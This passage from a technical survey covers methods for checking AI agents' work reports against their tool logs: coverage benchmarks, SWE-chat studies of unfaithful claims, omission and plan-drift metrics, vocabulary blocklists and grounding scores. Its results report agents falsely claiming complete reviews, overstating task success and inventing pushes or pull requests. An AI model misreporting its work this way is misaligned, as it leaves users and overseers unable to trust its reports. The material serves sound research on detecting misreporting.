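| It missed files and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| It missed files and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
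| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, so honesty about coverage doesn't indicate a thorough review, but it does alert readers to look further. Most misses after a false claim probably came from unread material, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't.

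Better coverage makes misleading reports less common overall, but not among the runs that remain incomplete. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and banning them in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files read rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the number of incomplete runs fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but misleading reports still fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%.

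These rates don't describe agents' work in general, because the tasks were demanding and Smyth and colleagues designed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. But most agents misreported their coverage even though the records of which files they had opened were already in their context. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) also found in *The Agent Knew* that showing a model its log or reminding it to re-check does not reliably correct its report. A checker outside the conversation should therefore compare the agent's report with its log.

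### Real actions stretched into larger results

Outside such tests, an agent is more likely to overstate what its work achieved than to invent the work. Yang and colleagues studied SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They looked at claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, and sorted 339 of these claims into four categories. Some claims fit more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

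| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent kept only the "Checked 236 files" line of a tool's output and reported "All clean"; a later check found a formatting error |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a healthy new release, but the health check belonged to the older version |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but had sent them to the wrong place |
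| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without a test that isolated it |

Overstated success is the hardest category to catch with a simple log lookup, because the log contains a real action that resembles the claim. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next try. A checker that only confirms that the agent tested the plugin would pass the report. It also has to compare what the test covered with everything the agent claimed.

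These shares describe errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded, so other errors may follow a different pattern. To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample and compared 435 work reports with the records that preceded them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). They counted a claim as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond them in some identifiable way, so a missing test was not enough by itself.

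The categories also became the basis of FaithDetector. It uses the model GPT-6 Astra to list the checkable claims in a report, compare each with the earlier records, and return a verdict with the evidence. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same material and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both on 2,356 claims by macro-F1. F1 combines precision $P$ with recall $r$, the share of the relevant claims found:

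$$F_1 = \frac{2Pr}{P + r}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of two such scores, one for finding unfaithful claims and one for recognising faithful ones.

| | FaithDetector | Simply asking the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 13.0% | 40.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Precision | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The gain of about 13 points comes mostly from the lower miss rate. The simple question let the model mention only what stood out, and any claim it skipped counted as faithful. FaithDetector had to go through the claims and was told which kinds of mismatch to look for. The comparison can't show which of these differences helped more. The scores also exclude claims that the human annotators could not resolve, which an agent in daily use would also encounter.

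FaithDetector raised some false alarms because it required too much evidence. In one session, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The log showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the command succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. The human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because no later step confirmed that the file was there.

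### What reports leave out, and how they drift toward the plan

A report can also mislead without a false sentence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work its final report covers, using 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. If $L$ is the list of actions in the log and $m$ is the number of those actions that at least one claim refers to, then

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{m}{|L|}$$

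Average omission was 0.906 in the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a usable report, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven. The typical session had 59 actions, and its report had four claims. Omission is not an error rate, because a useful summary doesn't list every file the agent opened. But a reader can't reconstruct the work from such a report. When a language model tried to work out from the report alone how many actions of each type the agent had taken, its F1 score averaged only 0.20.

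Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse report is a poor indicator of bad work.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift toward what the agent had planned. They reduced the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ to sequences of basic action types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then compared them by the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that occurs in the same order in both, even with other steps in between:

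$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

For example, suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and stops, then reports that it read the file, edited it and ran the tests. All three reported steps match the plan, but only two match the log, so the drift is 3/3 − 2/3, or 1/3. A positive value means the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the log.

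In the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median drift was zero, and drift was positive in 38.7%. Drift rose as the agent departed further from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of that correlation follows from the formula. If the log contains every planned step in order, whatever the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so drift can't be positive. But drift was usually positive in the sessions with the largest departures from the plan, which the formula doesn't require.

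A checker can use this finding to choose what to check first, by listing the steps that the agent planned but never took and looking for them in the report. In one session, an agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained only file reads, edits and a status check. In another, an agent reported creating a numbered pull request (a proposal to merge changes) after only inspecting existing work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not get a reliable count of such claims, because the judge they used failed its validation.

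### Who said what

If an agent mistakes its own guess for something the user said, it will treat the guess as settled. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested for this mistake in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, using a task from human psychology. They tested six open-weight models on pairs of words. The user supplied both words in half of the pairs, and the model invented the second word in the other half. The model then had to identify where the second word had come from.

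When the question followed immediately, every model correctly identified all its own words. Accuracy for the user's words varied from 48% to 100%, depending on the model and on how the task was divided into messages. In a second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before any questions. Without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, attributing most of the words they had generated to the user. Llama 3.3 70B still distinguished the two fairly well, but most of the other models barely did.

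After the delay, the models' stated confidence no longer depended on whether an answer was right, so it did not help identify wrong answers. Telling the models after each answer whether it was correct improved Llama 3.3's accuracy, but it led the smallest Gemma model to attribute its own words to the user, and the user's words to itself, more often than not.

The experiment differed greatly from an agent's ordinary work because the words were unconnected to any task. The models also came from the older Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default, and if that was short, some models may have lost the earliest messages. Newer agents may do much better, but newer models also make mistakes about authorship in realistic conversations. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a test built on everyday material such as group chats, found that models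 including Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently attributed statements to the wrong person.

The harness records the sender of every message, so a checker can search the log for the words and see who wrote them, without relying on a model's memory. If the agent writes "you confirmed that the timeout is safe" and the only matching message is its own, the claim conflicts with the log. Paraphrases are harder to check because a judge must decide whether any of the user's messages amounts to the confirmation.

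### Claims about memory and experience

Some agents keep information between sessions and make claims such as "I remember" or "I've learned how you work". Checking such a claim requires records of the memory system. Ikeda and Ishikawa audited Lita this way. Lita is a companion agent they built, and nine of their colleagues used it on Slack for about a month.

Lita had three layers of memory: facts about each user, observations of each user's habits, and a first-person account of how Lita itself was changing. In the second and third layers, a new entry that resembled an old one was supposed to raise the old one's confidence, but the audit found that this had never happened. The software compared entries by splitting them at the spaces and counting shared words, but the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. Every entry counted as one long word, so none matched, and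 all kept their starting confidence of 0.3.

| What Lita conveyed about itself | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It remembered past conversations | All 253 stored facts survived, and Lita retrieved 39 of them more than once | Supported |
| It understood users' interests | Lita stored 402 observations, discarded 296 and never strengthened one | Strengthening contradicted; understanding by other means unresolved |
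| Its conversations had changed it | The process meant to consolidate changes never ran | Consolidation contradicted; change by other means unresolved |

Lita's users could not tell the layer that worked from the ones that didn't. On a scale from 0 to 100%, they rated its memory of past conversations at 67% and its understanding of their interests at 50%. Only one of the nine accepted its claim to have changed. Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest that users notice a successful recall but cannot notice a discarded observation. This remains an interpretation, because there were only nine users and their anonymous ratings can't be matched to individual logs. However, the code and the complete record of what Lita stored establish with certainty that the memory system failed.

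Users could list what Lita had stored about them, but the list would have looked normal and would not have revealed the fault. A checker also needs the memory's history, including how often the agent updated, merged or deleted entries. If a work agent writes "I've refined my picture of your codebase over several sessions", the checker can test the claim by looking for entries that changed after the agent first wrote them.

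### What the log cannot show

The log records the tools' inputs and outputs but little of the model's reasoning between them. If an agent writes "I considered a longer timeout and rejected it", the log may have no entry to check this against. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any of the model's reasoning, typically in passages of about 40 characters. Claims about what the agent considered are therefore usually unresolved, and the agent can either drop them or give reasons that a reader can assess without knowing what the model considered.

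The same gap affects claims of careful checking. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed mathematical proof and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs, the model approved the proof and reported a line-by-line check, but it described the flawed step as the correct version from the standard argument, apparently without noticing the difference. A log would show that the model received the whole file, which is consistent with its claim. Finding the error requires comparing the report's description of the step with the file's text.

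A check that starts from the claims in a report cannot catch omissions. The 213 OverclaimBench runs that didn't mention the gap would pass such a check if every sentence in their reports was supported. To catch omissions, the checker also needs to start from the user's request. It lists what the task required, searches the log for each item, and checks whether the report discloses anything missing. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* has a separate category for required actions that never took place. If the agent in the worked report had left out claim 1, comparing the 12 files in the repository with the 9 in the log would still have revealed the three it never opened.

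## Vocabulary blocklists: what word lists catch and miss

Comparing a report with the log means finding the right entry for every claim. A vocabulary blocklist needs only the report's text and a list of patterns, so ordinary software can run it almost instantly. But because the software doesn't look at the evidence, a match shows only that a claim uses wording that often goes with missing evidence. The agent still has to check whether the claim is supported.

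### What belongs on the list

The most useful patterns pick out wording that implies a specific piece of evidence, because the agent can then look for it.

| Kind of wording | Examples | Evidence that should exist |
|---|---|---|
| Prior proof | "as we determined earlier", "it is well established" | An earlier step that produced the finding |
| Vague authority | "studies show", "experts agree" | A source that the agent opened |
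| Completion | "verified", "all tests pass", "every file" | A finished tool call with the same result and scope |
| Unsourced numbers | "this cuts costs by 40%", with no citation | The figure in a document or a tool's output |
| Human experience | "in my years as an engineer" | None, because an agent can't have had the experience |

A pattern for catching unsourced numbers has to detect a missing citation as well as a number. *Hallucination detectors*, a documentation page for a small open-source monitoring tool, describes a rule that flags percentages and statistics with no source in the material the model received. The tool also flags phrases such as "currently" and "the latest version", because the facts they describe go out of date. The page gives no error rates, but it warns that false alarms are common when the model has up-to-date information. An agent that has just searched the web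 usually has such information.

Patterns that flag claims of human experience have to be narrow enough to catch an agent claiming a career or a childhood without also flagging statements that could be true. "I ran the tests" describes work that can be checked in the log, and "I remember that you prefer short reports" may be true of an agent with stored memories.

Lists of stylistic habits serve a different purpose. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built lists of the words and phrases that models overuse. They generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing with each model and compared how often a pattern $p$ appeared there and in human text:

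$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

In text written by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text. A high ratio shows that a phrase is typical of a model, but it doesn't measure whether a claim is supported by evidence. A blocklist can therefore flag a supported sentence because it contains a cliché and miss an invented finding written in plain prose.

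### The list applied to the worked report

Suppose the agent's list starts with patterns for "all N files" (where N is any number), "a study found" and "as we established". The table shows which of the eight claims, five of them unsupported, the list catches as it grows.

| Patterns | Claims flagged | Correct flags | Unsupported claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "all N files", "a study found", "as we established" | 1, 6, 7 | 3 of 3 | 2, 5 |
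| The same, plus "passes" | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 4 of 4 | 5 |
| The same, plus "recommends" and "should" | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 4 of 6 | 5 |

Adding "passes" to the blocklist catches claim 2, "The test suite passes". Adding "recommends" and "should" catches nothing new and wrongly flags claims 4 and 8, so precision falls from 100% to 67%.

The perfect score in the second row is partly luck. The list would still have flagged claim 2 if all the tests had passed, and claim 1 if the agent had read all 12 files, even though both claims would then have been supported.

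No sensible pattern catches claim 5, "Five retries cause most outages [A]", because it has a citation and ordinary wording. A pattern for "most" would match it, but would also match claim 4's supported advice to use "at most three retries". A pattern for "cause" would match only claim 5 here, but in a longer report it would flag every causal claim, whether or not the sources backed it. Like any check that starts from the report's own sentences, a word list also can't flag what the report leaves out.

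### How well words predict unsupported content

Nobody seems to have published how often a word list misses unsupported claims in agents' reports, or how often it flags supported ones. The closest studies test phrase lists as part of a larger check, or use words to predict a different kind of error.

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, used language models as judges of agents' logs. GPA stands for "goal, plan, action", and each judge covers one quality, such as logical consistency or adherence to the plan. An automatic optimiser rewrote the judges' prompts using errors that people had labelled. The original prompts for these two qualities contained no suspicious phrases, but the rewritten ones do:

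| Judge | Phrases | When to flag them |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | "recognizing that", "we know that", "it is well established", "as we determined earlier" | No verification step came before |
| Logical consistency | "I will assume", "For this demonstration", "Let's simulate" | The agent may be inventing data |
| Plan adherence | "based on my understanding" | The plan required a lookup |
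| Plan adherence | "After verification" | The log contains no verification call |

Most of these entries pair a phrase with a condition that the judge has to check in the log. For example, "after verification" is harmless if the verification appears in the log.

With the optimised prompts, the consistency judge caught 88.8% of labelled errors on general research tasks, up from 83.6% with hand-written prompts, and 83.1% on coding tasks, up from 49.8%. The phrases can't account for all of the improvement, because they occupy only a few lines of a prompt with twelve headings, which also cover formatting, tool use and arithmetic, and the labelled errors include faults such as a missing end marker. The coding test used only 16 logs, and the catch rates don't show whether false alarms also rose.

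Word choice did predict errors in a study of classroom transcripts. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 to label what teachers were doing in mathematics lessons and to explain each label briefly. They trained a classifier on 24,190 of the explanations to predict from single words whether the label was right. It reached an F1 score of 0.83 on 6,110 other explanations. Random splitting may have inflated the score, because different models' explanations of the same remark could appear in both the training and test sets.

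Explanations of wrong labels were five times as likely to rely on hedges such as "might" and "could", and twice as likely to use words such as "think" and "realize". Explanations of correct labels used more causal words, such as "because" and "therefore".

This doesn't justify putting hedges on a list for unsupported content. A wrong label is a different kind of error from a claim without evidence, and agents often overstate their work in confident terms such as "Done" or "All clean". Flagging hedges would also penalise honest sentences such as "The timeout may be safe, but I did not test it", and an agent that removed the hedge to avoid a flag would make its report worse. Causal words don't show that a claim is supported, since "because" can join two supported facts with an invented link. These studies include no comparable figures for certainty words such as "verified" or "clearly".

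### Putting the list in the instructions

The simplest way to use a list is to tell the model not to write the phrases on it. Ikeda and Ishikawa did this with Lita, their companion agent, whose early messages were too poetic. They first added a one-line instruction not to sound like a poem, and when that failed, they named nine forbidden expressions and gave examples. They included this list in the prompt for Lita's messages but not in the prompt for its private notes about itself. The nine expressions appeared in about 1% of the messages and 17.4% of the notes.

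The list probably accounts for much of that gap, although messages and private notes are different kinds of writing. It had less effect on similar words. Sensory words that the list did not name were still about twice as frequent in Lita's messages as in its users' messages, after adjusting for length. The instructions also banned the ellipsis, yet it appeared in 13% of Lita's replies to users. An agent told to avoid "verified" may likewise write "confirmed" without any more evidence.

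Naming a phrase may even make the model more likely to use it. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) described this effect for topics that a model has to avoid. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured it for single words with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of 2,500 prompts had one obvious answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and the instructions banned that word. If $P_0$ is the probability that the model would give the word without a ban, the chance that it breaks the ban is roughly

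$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2.95 + 2.76 P_0)}}$$

This gives 5% when $P_0$ is close to 0 and 45% when it is close to 1, so the ban is least effective against the words the model is most likely to use.

However, naming the word raised its probability in only 27% of the failures, compared with 13% of the successes. In the other failures, the ban lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it.

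Other evidence on this rebound is mixed. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models become more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it, especially when related text follows the instruction. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a forbidden concept remained detectable inside models, but generally less so than when the prompt mentioned it without a ban. Neither result shows how often a current agent would write "as we established" in a long report after being told to avoid it.

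Rana suggests describing what to avoid without naming it, but does not test this. One could ask an agent directly for the missing evidence: "For each earlier finding, give the step that produced it."

### Blocking words during generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Software can block certain tokens by setting their probability to zero before the model chooses the next one. Roush, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Most Language Models can be Poets too*, tested such a filter on books written without the letter "e". GPT-2, an early model, broke the rule against "e" 28.2% of the time without the filter and never with it. But when the filter removed many likely tokens, the model sometimes repeated itself or produced gibberish.

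The filter can also block words that aren't on the list, because many words share tokens. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a model builds "catatonic" from the tokens "cat" and "atonic", so banning the word's first token blocks every word that starts with the token "cat". Banning 8,000 patterns this way reduced the quality of Gemma's stories to 28 out of 100, as scored by GPT-5.

Paech and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the model finish a banned phrase first. The software then returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and has the model choose again:

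$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The strength $s$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0.5, the software divides the probability by 100,000, so the model can still use the phrase if it has no good alternative. This method suppressed all 8,000 patterns without lowering the quality score, but it cut generation speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list. A list for unsupported content would be much shorter and should slow generation less.

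In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) compared instructions with blocking in the party game Taboo, where a player must describe a target word without using certain related words. They tested two open models on 194 Italian cards. Without any ban, only about a quarter to a third of the descriptions followed the rules.

| Model | Ban in the prompt | Tokens blocked in advance | Words blocked once complete |
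|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

Almost all the remaining failures under blocking were descriptions that gave away the target word, which the software did not block. For the model that reasoned first, a plain instruction worked better than either kind of blocking. Blocking tokens in advance was also too broad. One card's forbidden phrase contained the Italian words for "for" and "the", so the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words that began the same way.

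Blocking phrases is a poor way to prevent unsupported content, even when it works perfectly. It would stop the model from writing "all tests pass" after a clean test run as well as after a failed one. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial model providers don't always offer.

### Matching patterns in the finished text

Running a pattern match on the finished draft avoids these problems. The agent doesn't have to give the model the list, and the software can check the whole sentence along with any citation. By then the log also contains the work the sentence describes. Rana likewise recommends filtering output in critical applications, because instructions alone can fail.

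Matching words still ignores context. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) describes the same weakness in word lists used to remove hateful pages from training data. Such lists miss hateful pages that avoid the listed words and wrongly remove academic pages that discuss those words. An agent's list would flag the sentence "The README says 'all tests pass', but two fail", even though it reports the evidence correctly. Skipping quotations and code blocks prevents some of these false alarms, but it also misses any unsupported claim that the agent has put in quotation marks, so each quotation still needs a separate check against its source.

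### What to do with a match

The software can block the report, ask the agent to rewrite the sentence, or send the claim to a closer check.

Blocking makes sense only for wording with almost no legitimate use, such as an agent's claim to have worked as an engineer for years. Blocking other wording also stops true statements. The monitoring tool's documentation recommends recording most hallucination flags or alerting a person, who then decides whether to act.

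Rewriting is riskier because it can remove the flagged words without removing the unsupported claim. If the agent deletes "As we established earlier" from claim 7, the flag disappears, but the untested claim that the timeout is safe stays in the report. The deletion also removes the part that the log contradicted, which makes the remaining claim harder to catch.

The Taboo experiment shows that models can convey a meaning without using banned words. People guessed the target from 38.1% of the descriptions written under blocking, compared with 23.4% of those written under a plain instruction, though the size of the difference is uncertain because only eight people took part. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking pushed the models towards more precise paraphrases. Paraphrasing also lets unsupported claims get past a blocklist, since a model can replace "a study found" with "research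 points to" without any study behind it.

In a closer check, the checker uses each matched phrase to decide where to look: the last test run for "passes", the list of files read for "all N files", and the citation for "a study found". The claim stays in the report if the evidence is there. Otherwise, the agent can do the missing work or withdraw the claim. The software should run the list on the first draft and keep each flag attached to its claim until the check is finished, even if the agent rewords the sentence.

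### Building and pruning a list

To build a list from evidence, people first label the claims in a sample of the agent's reports as supported or unsupported. They have to label ordinary claims as well as suspicious ones, or they can't count what the list misses. They can then adapt Paech and colleagues' ratio to compare the two groups:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{unsupported}}(p)}{f_{\text{supported}}(p)}$$

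Here $f$ is the share of claims in each group that contain the pattern $p$. The counts below are invented and assume 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. A new catch is an unsupported claim that no pattern higher in the table matches.

| Pattern | Unsupported matches | Supported matches | Ratio | Precision | New catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as we established" | 10 | 2 | 45 | 83% | 10 |
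| "studies show", no citation | 12 | 3 | 36 | 80% | 12 |
| "verified" | 15 | 25 | 5.4 | 38% | 14 |
| "earlier" | 9 | 31 | 2.6 | 23% | 1 |
| "should" | 8 | 92 | 0.8 | 8% | 5 |

"Should" does not belong on the list because its ratio is below 1, meaning its precision is lower than the 10% expected from picking claims at random. "Earlier" looks better, but most of its catches are also caught by "as we established", and it adds only one new catch for up to 31 false alarms. More than half of the flags from "verified" are false alarms, but it may be worth keeping if a quick search of the log can settle each flag.

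The three remaining patterns catch 36 of the 100 unsupported claims. If no supported claim matches more than one pattern, they also wrongly flag 30 supported claims, for a precision of 55%. So even a well-pruned list can miss most of the unsupported claims, leaving them for other checks to catch.

A pattern can look reliable by chance when it has only a few matches. One that is right only 37% of the time will still be right three times out of three in about 5% of samples, and someone who tries hundreds of patterns will find several such flukes. The final list therefore needs a test on reports that weren't used to choose the patterns. Each report should go entirely into either the selection set or the test set, because claims from the same report often share wording.

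One list may not suit every task. Ahtisham and colleagues got better at detecting the harder kinds of error by training a separate classifier for each type of label. An agent that both reviews code and summarises research could similarly flag "passes" only in claims about tests, since in a research summary the word may describe a law or a river. The list also needs retesting when the underlying model changes. Paech and colleagues found that the phrases models overuse are similar within a model family but differ between families, and the same may be true of the phrases that accompany unsupported claims.

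## Grounding scores: measuring whether cited evidence supports a claim

None of the checks described so far catches claim 5 of the worked report, "Five retries cause most outages [A]". To catch it, a checker has to compare the claim with the text of guide A. A grounding score expresses the result as a number, for one claim or for a whole report.

### From a passage to a score

The checker first chooses the text to compare with the claim. The copy in the agent's log is usually the best one to use, because a web page may change after the agent reads it. The checker can use the whole page, but may then miss the sentence that decides whether the claim is supported. It can instead search the page for the passages closest to the claim, but a short extract may leave that sentence out.

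The checker then decides whether the text entails the claim (gives sufficient evidence for it), contradicts it or doesn't address it. Guide A entails "The guide recommends at most three retries", contradicts "The guide recommends five retries" and doesn't address the cause of outages. Many checkers give only two verdicts, supported and not supported, so contradicted and unaddressed claims both count as not supported. Others return a probability of support, which the agent turns into a verdict with a cut-off.

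Finally, the checker combines the results for the individual claims, most simply as the fraction with support (3/8 for the worked report).

### Trained classifiers and judges

An entailment classifier is a model trained on text-claim pairs with labels such as "supported". HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), from the company Vectara, takes a text and a claim and returns the probability that the claim is faithful to the text. MiniCheck, a similar classifier, was trained on synthetic examples.

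A judge is a general language model prompted with the text and the claim. RAGAS, a toolkit for testing systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, uses a judge for its faithfulness score. The judge splits an answer into statements and checks whether the documents support each one. The score is the fraction of statements that are supported.

Kamelhar compared HHEM and RAGAS on 200 claims from FEVER, a public collection of claims with human labels and evidence from Wikipedia. HHEM was right on 86% of them and RAGAS, with GPT-5.4 as its judge, on 88%. HHEM had an advantage because its training data included FEVER.

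LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* covers a wider range of text, with 11 datasets of documents and claims. It ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, which gives equal importance to both kinds of error:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate}}{2}$$

Random guessing scores 50%. In November 2026 the top five published systems scored between 78.5% and 79.5%, according to Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*. All five were "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, a checker that combines two decision models with a frontier language model. They compared it with each of its parts on 2,992 of the benchmark's claims:

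| Checker | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 32.2% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 33.4% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model as judge | 20.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 22.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |

The two models have almost equal balanced accuracy but make different errors. Suppose an agent's reports contain 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. Model A would catch 68 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 95 supported ones. The frontier model would catch 80 and wrongly flag about 183, so 30% of its flags would be correct, compared with 42% for model A. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) also reports that a decision model and a frontier judge tied on the main measure but made different errors.

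Longer documents were harder to check. Model A's balanced accuracy was 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more, although the mix of datasets also changed with length.

Small classifiers can fail on material unlike their training data. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, report that MiniCheck scored 77.4% on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark but did no better than guessing on scientific claims (50.0%) and claims that required arithmetic (51.3%). Their own classifier, which is about a seventh of the size and writes a short explanation before its verdict, scored 64.7% on the scientific claims but only 52.2% on the arithmetic ones. Adding about 1,000 scientific and arithmetic examples to its training data raised the arithmetic score to 61.0%. An agent that can run code should therefore use it to calculate totals and percentages instead of relying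 on a classifier.

Larger models are also better at detecting subtle errors. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on a test of fine-grained errors was 68.4%, while three general models scored between 87% and 90%.

Judges often make the opposite error and reject claims that the source supports. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges on one long report covering 25 topics. The researchers had edited about 60% of its cited claims to introduce errors, and a person reviewed every label. The judges rejected 86% to nearly 100% of the edited claims, depending on the type of edit. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the cited source supported.

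The F1 scores for supported claims ranged only from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B scored similarly, at 0.67 and 0.65, but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported claims and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. Based on their scores, they accepted about 14% and 2% of the unsupported claims, respectively. The rejection rates for supported claims are rough because only about 115 of the 624 pairs of claims and citations were supported. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy.

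Giving a judge better evidence doesn't remove these errors. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines 62 errors a fact-checking system made on claims for which evidence existed. In 56 of them, the model had received all the evidence and still gave the wrong verdict. The system's document collections contained all the evidence it needed, so the test doesn't show how often an ordinary web search would miss evidence.

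### Deletion tests and whether the agent used its source

A deletion test removes the cited text and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the same answer. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use this idea to choose and train better citations. Let $C$ be everything the model read, $E$ the cited sentences, $R$ the response, and $C \setminus E$ the text without the cited sentences. Two quantities describe the citation:

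$$\text{Prob-Drop}(E) = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{Prob-Hold}(E) = \log p(R \mid E) - \log p(R \mid C)$$

Prob-Drop is high if the response depends on the cited sentences. Prob-Hold is close to zero or positive if those sentences are enough on their own. Adding the two cancels the shared term:

$$\text{Reward}(E) = \log p(R \mid E) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus E)$$

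Suppose the model gives claim 4 a probability of 0.50 with the full context, 0.02 without the guide's sentence about retries, and 0.40 with that sentence alone. With natural logarithms, Prob-Drop is 3.2, Prob-Hold is −0.2 and the reward is 3.0. If the agent had cited an unrelated sentence, deleting it would hardly change the claim's probability from 0.50, and the sentence alone would give the claim little support, so the reward would be low or negative.

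The method needs no human labels. It raised the citation F1 score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 73.8% to 79.1% on a test with long documents. That score measures how well a model chooses its citations, so it can't be compared with a classifier's accuracy at catching unsupported claims.

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) tests whether a sentence's sensitivity to changes in the source text reveals missing support. The method's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77 on summary-style text and 0.63 on short answers. Two trained classifiers ranked the sentences more accurately.

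Deletion tests can give a low score to a citation that supports its claim. This happens when two pages contain the same fact, because deleting one barely changes the claim's probability while the other remains. It can also happen when the model learned the fact in training, because it may then write the claim with or without the page. Like blocking words during generation, the test also requires access to the model's token probabilities.

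A citation is called correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on that source to write the claim. Classifiers and judges test correctness, while deletion tests are closer to testing faithfulness.

A model can produce a correct but unfaithful citation by writing an answer from memory and then attaching a page that agrees with it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They compared an ordinary model with three search agents trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The training did not reduce the rate, and one agent was slightly worse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites an earlier finding of up to 57%, so the rate appears to vary greatly with the model and how it is measured.

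A claim with a correct but unfaithful citation is still supported, because a reader who opens the page will find the evidence. But if the agent had already settled on an answer, it may have stopped at the first page that supported it and ignored others that didn't. Checking the log can catch some of these cases. If the agent wrote the claim before it opened the page, it can't have based the claim on that page, and it should also search for evidence against the claim.

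### GSAR: a weighted score with three actions

A plain fraction treats a guess and a measured result as equally important, and gives no guidance on what to do next. Kamelhar designed GSAR, short for Grounding-Stratified Adaptive Replanning, to address both problems. A judge first sorts the claims into four groups, and software then calculates

$$S = \frac{W(G) + W(K)}{W(G) + W(U) + \rho W(X) + W(K)}$$

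| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
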